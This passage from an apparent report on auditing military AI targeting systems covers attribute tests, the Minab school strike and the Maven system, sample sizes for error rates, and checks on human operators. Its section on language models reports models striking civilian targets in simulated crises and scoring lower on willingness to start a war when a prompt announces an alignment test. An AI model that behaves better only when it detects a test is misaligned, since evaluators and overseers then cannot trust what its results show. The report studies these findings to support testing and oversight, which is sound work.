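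Removing attributes one at a time can also give false reassurance. If bus routes carry the same information as night journeys, the system may produce almost the same list when only one of them is removed, and reviewers would wrongly conclude that neither matters. They should therefore also remove related attributes together.

Reviewers can test an attribute's effect without retraining the system by changing that attribute in a stored record, as in the earlier example of recorded religion. But the altered record may describe nobody real. If a man's birthplace is changed to the southern valley but he still phones 30 relatives in the northern one, he is unlike anyone in the data, and reviewers can learn little from the system's output about him. Swapping values between people with otherwise similar records is safer. For cameras, reviewers can have one actor walk the same path with and without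 a white cane.

After these tests, reviewers record why they kept, restricted or dropped each attribute, and who approved the decision. Improved accuracy is not an adequate reason, because the district where a person sleeps might improve accuracy too, even though sleeping there doesn't make anyone a lawful target. Later reviewers can check the record when the army moves the system to another city. The record would also help a court decide whether a commander had reasonable grounds to trust the software.

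### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher figure.

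The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it as part of the base, and that officers at Central Command used that label to draw up the coordinates without checking it against current imagery. Satellite images showed a fence, put up between 2013 and 2016, separating the school from the base. They showed that the watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. The school also had an online presence going back years.

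Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* concluded that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. The weapons seem to have hit the places planners had chosen, so a more accurate missile would not have helped.

AI's role took longer to emerge. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also reported that people were at fault. Bloomberg later investigated, drawing on accounts from people involved in the military's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary of the findings, military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System recommended it for attack on the first day. Maven is a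 decision-support platform that grew out of the programme used in Somalia. Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes.

These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People created the label and failed to update it, so software was not the original cause. But Maven apparently turned an old entry into a new recommendation, and the faster pace left less time to question it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but a human decision based on the same outdated label would be no safer.

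Staff may also have had warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. If the CNN account is right, officials could ignore the alerts. To work, an expiry date would have had to block the target until an analyst checked a new image, which was surely feasible for a fixed building that satellites could photograph.

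The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, and said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told a congressional committee in May that the attack on the school "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the later delay was due to failures that went back years and needed more examination. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

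Lawyers also disagree about whether the strike was a crime. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was, because the United States had failed to verify the target and had acted recklessly. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's description of the failure as "beyond mere negligence". In March, Just Security wrote that a war-crimes prosecution was unlikely under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which generally requires intent and knowledge, and suggested a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law. Later reports of ignored warnings strengthen the case for recklessness, but they don't show that any particular officer knew the building was a school. A breach of the duty to verify is much easier to establish than the crime, because that duty depends on what checks were feasible.

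Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, says that Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still can't correct the official databases, so an entry that one analyst has found to be wrong may remain available to other planners.

### Who would do the reviewing

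A lawyer who sees only a finished target file can't carry out this audit. Just Security points out that American military lawyers take part at each level of the targeting process, but that a legal review relying on the old label would not have exposed the mistake. Reviewers need access to the data behind the label and colleagues who understand statistics and know the region.

The Pentagon had begun to build some of that capacity. Its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm contained 11 objectives and 133 actions, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). The plan also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress made a legal requirement in 2023 (Hunke, Center for Civilians in Conflict), though that requirement doesn't guarantee the centre enough staff.

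NHPR's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the programme heavily, despite unanimous objections from the top commanders he had polled. Turse (2026) adds in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and it linked their absence partly to the staff cuts. It is uncertain whether they would have caught the error, but such a team could compare a label with a recent photograph. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration of the programme.

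The office that independently tests American weapons under realistic conditions has shrunk too. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to about 45. Companies and the armed services still run their own tests, but both have an interest in seeing a system enter service.

What reviewers can examine depends largely on the contract. If an army buys a finished model without the right to inspect its training records, its reviewers can't trace the labels and may not get a list of the attributes. In its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, the REAIM commission, an international group of experts on military AI, argued for building in legal and ethical requirements from the start. For targeting software, the conditions of purchase should therefore include the register, the history of the labels and the right to retest after every update. The buyer has far more leverage before signing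 than after commanders depend on the system.

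## Testing error rates before deployment

Once reviewers know which attributes a system uses and whether its labels are sound, they can measure how often it is wrong. They need its false-positive rate, its precision given the expected share of fighters where it will be used, and the share of civilians present that it fails to detect.

### Which groups and settings to test

SIPRI suggests that weapons reviews could test for discriminatory outputs across demographic variables. Its examples of bias cover gender, ethnicity, disability, age, class, language and culture. Auditors should also test the system on the civilians who most resemble fighters in the data it uses. In phone records these include journalists, policemen and fighters' relatives, and on camera they include hunters and farmers carrying tools. SKYNET's test largely left such people out. For an autonomous weapon that selects people,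 the test must also cover medics, the wounded and soldiers who are surrendering.

A setting is any combination of place, season, time of day and sensor that could change the result. A heat camera that detects people on a frozen road may miss them against warm tarmac in August. Testers of a decision-support system that uses phone data need wartime records, because displacement changes where people sleep and whom they call.

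To measure how many civilians a system misses, testers need scenes in which they know who is present. They could place volunteers in buildings, including people with children, wheelchair users and people without phones, and compare the system's count with the real one. They would need to do this for each building, because a district average would hide overcounts and undercounts that cancel out.

### How many cases a test needs

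If a system wrongly marks a share *p* of civilians as targets, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. Testers who see no errors in *n* cases can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If they see one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

| False-positive rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
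|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Testers need separate cases for each group in each setting. Six groups in four settings make 24 combinations, so testers would need 72,000 error-free cases in total to show an error rate of at most 0.1% in each. They would need 720,000 to show a rate of at most 0.01%, which is roughly the rate that gave 90% precision in the earlier city example.

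A system that marks none of 3,000 civilians as targets in a test could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 0.1%. At that rate, it would mark about 1,000 civilians in that city along with 900 fighters, so more than half the people on its list would be civilians.

A test of this size will also fail many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. Developers will be tempted to try again after a failure, which weakens the test. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% should pass only 5% of the time, but if its developers can run the test ten times on fresh cases and report only the best result, its chance of passing rises to 40%. Testers should fix the number of cases and the pass mark beforehand and report every attempt.

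All of this assumes that the test cases are independent. Suppose testers film 30 people and take 100 images of each. If the software mistakes a man's walking stick for a rifle in one image, it will probably do so in the next, so the 3,000 images provide little more evidence than 30 would. If the software makes no errors across 30 people, testers can claim only an error rate below about 10%. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and warns that correlated errors can make results look more certain than they are. Errors can also be correlated across people. Three thousand residents of one valley share the same roads and phone masts, so testers should sample several valleys.

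Testing whether autonomous weapons that select people as targets will recognize surrender is a serious problem, because few recordings of real surrenders exist and developers would have to stage them. If 60 actors surrendered in front of the sensor and the weapon held fire every time, it could still shoot nearly one surrendering soldier in 20 in actual use. Filming each actor from more angles would hardly lower that figure.

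Auditors can check precision with far fewer cases. They run a decision-support system over the real population without acting on the results, then investigate a random sample of the people it marks. Thirty correct marks out of 30 would support a precision of at least 90%. Auditors must establish each person's status from evidence the system did not use, and count a mark as correct only if the person meets the legal standard for a target. It is unclear whether the reported check of Lavender's list applied that standard. Such a check also does not measure how often the system fails to detect civilians.

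### Comparing two groups

Suppose an audit finds 12 errors among 6,000 civilians from the majority and 30 among 3,000 from a minority. The false-positive rates are 0.2% and 1.0%. If there were no real difference, the 42 errors would split about 28 to 14, because the majority sample is twice as large. Auditors can compare the gap with the amount that chance usually produces:

z = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

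Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes, and *p* is the rate for both groups combined (42 in 9,000, or 0.47%). The denominator is about 0.15 percentage points and the gap between the rates is 0.8 percentage points, so z is about 5.2. Statisticians usually treat a z above 2 as hard to explain by chance, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million tests.

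Small samples can hide a real gap in error rates between groups. One error among 600 majority civilians and three among 300 minority civilians is a sixfold difference in rates, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in nine if the true rates were equal. An army that tests few members of a minority will seldom find a gap, and it should not present that as evidence of equal treatment. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. If auditors make 20 comparisons and flag every difference above 2 standard errors, they have roughly a 60% chance of at least one false alarm when no real gaps exist, so they need a stricter limit when they compare many groups.

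The auditor may conclude from the figures for 9,000 civilians that the system treats minority civilians worse in the setting tested. The figures don't show the cause, which could be a proxy, poor images or skewed labels. Different shares of fighters in each group could also explain some of the gap, so the auditor should calculate precision for each group too.

The auditor can then ask for changes. In the invented results below, developers try dropping the attribute that seems to cause the gap and, separately, raising the threshold for everyone.

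| Version | Majority civilians marked | Minority civilians marked | Fighters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20% | 1.00% | 90% |
| Attribute dropped | 0.20% | 0.25% | 86% |
| Higher threshold | 0.05% | 0.25% | 60% |

Dropping the attribute nearly closes the gap and loses few fighters. Raising the threshold protects more civilians overall, but it loses a third of the fighters and leaves minority civilians five times as likely as others to be listed. An army could raise the threshold only for members of the minority, but the system would then need to know who they are. After any of these changes, the developers need fresh cases for the next test, because they have fitted the new version to the old ones.

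Neither change brings the rate close to 0.01%, so the auditor should not accept either version's marks as grounds for attack in the city. Restricting where the system is used may help. On a front line with 500 soldiers and 50 remaining civilians, a system with a rate of 0.25% would wrongly mark about one civilian in every eight such places. But those 50 may be mostly old or disabled people, for whom the tested rate may not hold. If no suitable place remains, or there are too few cases to tell, the auditor should refuse deployment.

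### What error rates leave out

Error rates can't reveal mistakes in the labels used to measure them. They can also become misleading when enemies learn what a system looks for and change their behaviour. *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, a 2026 paper, describes a simulated drone defence episode in which a language model assigned interceptors while the intruding drones looked like birds. The model saw all four intruders but sent interceptors after only one of them and both civilian drones, and an intruder got through. When the experimenters repeated the episode with a one-sentence warning about disguises, the model sent an interceptor after every intruder and left the birds and civilian drones alone. One pair of episodes is too few to estimate an error rate, but a test with undisguised intruders would have missed the problem. Auditors could ask a separate team to play the enemy and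 try to look like civilians.

Fighters' adaptation to a targeting system endangers civilians as well as troops. If fighters switch from prepaid phones to ordinary contracts, a system that uses prepaid phones as an attribute will identify fewer fighters but still flag migrant workers. Developers who then retrain the system may teach it to treat ordinary contracts as suspicious.

New terrain can have a similar effect, as it did for Maven's first models. Auditors should therefore hold back one whole town or region from the training data and test the system there. A random tenth of the records from places the developers already know would be a much easier test.

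### Testing operators and the system together

A decision-support system's error rate does not measure how many of its mistakes operators will catch. Richard and colleagues point out that operators approve more of a system's recommendations when the system improves and also when approval becomes routine. A 99% approval rate could therefore mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking its recommendations.

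*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes deliberately wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from an earlier survey in nine countries.

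When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier pictures, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the public did so an estimated 18.2% of the time. The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but those include rounds in which the advice was right. Cadets reportedly rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds, but this figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

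The cadets in the experiment had an easier task than officers in a real targeting cell would. They answered before they saw the advice, and on the easier pictures they could check each aircraft against a guide. An officer confirming a name on a list has already seen the recommendation and has no guide to what a fighter's file looks like. Officers could therefore accept mistakes much more often than the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped the cadets, but they cannot prove it because the groups also differed in other ways and took the survey three years apart. One practical lesson is to have officers judge a file before they see its score.

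Auditors can test the human review of a particular system by mixing files with known answers into the officers' normal work. Suppose the system marks 200 people in these files as targets, of whom 180 are fighters and 20 are civilians, and officers approve 170 of the fighters and 15 of the civilians. The share who are fighters rises from 90% of those marked to 92% of those approved, so the human check has added very little. With only 20 civilians in the test, the rate at which officers approve civilians could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine tenths.

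Including more wrong files in the test would give a more precise estimate of how often officers miss the system's mistakes, but could make the officers unusually suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate, so a test with many errors would make officers look better at catching them than they would be with a more accurate system. It is better to spread the files over several weeks, at the pace and workload expected in combat, and to use many officers, since a hundred decisions by one tired officer are not independent. Auditors should also check whether officers catch mistakes about some groups less often than others.

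### Tests of language models

Language models complicate testing because they can propose whole courses of action. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options.

The best-known test of how such models choose targets used models that newer ones have since replaced. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each run, one model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions on the menu were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Gemini-2.5 struck a civilian object in 16.7% of runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. The expected civilian deaths per strike on a dual-use or civilian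 target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a single-question test would have missed.

Those percentages count a run as a breach if it included even one civilian strike, and a run contained up to 252 choices. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, or about 1.4% of its choices if it made all 252. Thirty runs is also a small sample, since 5 breaches in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 35%. The study could distinguish Gemini-2.5 from LLaMA-3.1, but with ten runs per model in each region it had little chance of detecting a moderate regional bias. Strikes made up much of the menu, and there was no human comparison. The menu also named the targets, so the study measured whether a model would strike a known hospital, not whether it could recognise one.

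*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The share of legally compliant decisions ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, which can run on a laptop. Compressing the Llama model to save memory cut its score to 7.5%. The models also made worse tactical decisions in towns than in open country. Three of the nine models also marked the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, so the scores may favour those three.

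Answering questions about the rules is much less demanding than applying them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. A model that correctly answers a question about the rule against excessive civilian harm may still misidentify the people in a house.

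A model may also behave better when the prompt indicates a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence that announced a test of human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3. Starting a war is a different decision from choosing a target, but the effect appeared in all 20 models. Auditors should run the same cases with and without obvious signs of a test, and give more weight to the results without them.

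### Conditions for approval and reasons to test again

An approval should name the software version, threshold, data sources, place and operators it covers, and should expire on a fixed date. An auditor could reasonably set these conditions for a decision-support system.

1. In every group and setting, precision stays above the required minimum even at the upper limit of the false-positive rate and the lowest plausible share of fighters.
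2. No group has a much higher error rate than the others unless the auditor has found the reason and judged it acceptable.
3. The system detects civilians from every group reliably enough for officers to judge proportionality.
4. Operators working at the planned pace reject most of the mistakes that auditors plant.
5. A named officer can suspend the system at once.

An autonomous weapon's error rates must be low enough without the fourth condition. Like the ICRC, most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit them to objects that are military by nature. The need for large test samples supports that advice, because testers can find thousands of tanks and lorries much more easily than thousands of people surrendering.

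The conditions can stop holding even if the software doesn't change. Richard and colleagues warn that test evidence can go out of date while the official record still shows an unchanged system. Changes in the war, as well as in the code, should therefore trigger a new audit.

| Event | Why the old results may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain, compress or adjust the software | Its errors may change, as they did for the compressed model in *WARBENCH* |
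| Many civilians flee or return | The population no longer matches the test sample |
| Fighters change their phones, vehicles or disguises | Old attributes find fewer fighters and proportionally more civilians |
| Commanders move the system or a new season begins | Nobody has measured its errors there |
| Officers get less time per target or almost stop rejecting names | The human check may have become a formality |

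Auditors also need a way to notice changes that nobody reports. Suppose they approved a system at 90% precision. Each month, analysts who cannot see the scores investigate a random 50 of the people it marked, including people whom nobody attacked. If precision is still 90%, the analysts should expect to find about five mistakes, and they will find ten or more in only about one month in 40. Ten mistakes is therefore a reasonable trigger for suspending the system and starting a new audit. If precision had fallen to 75%, they would find at least ten in about five months out of six. Commanders who want to catch smaller declines would need more investigations.
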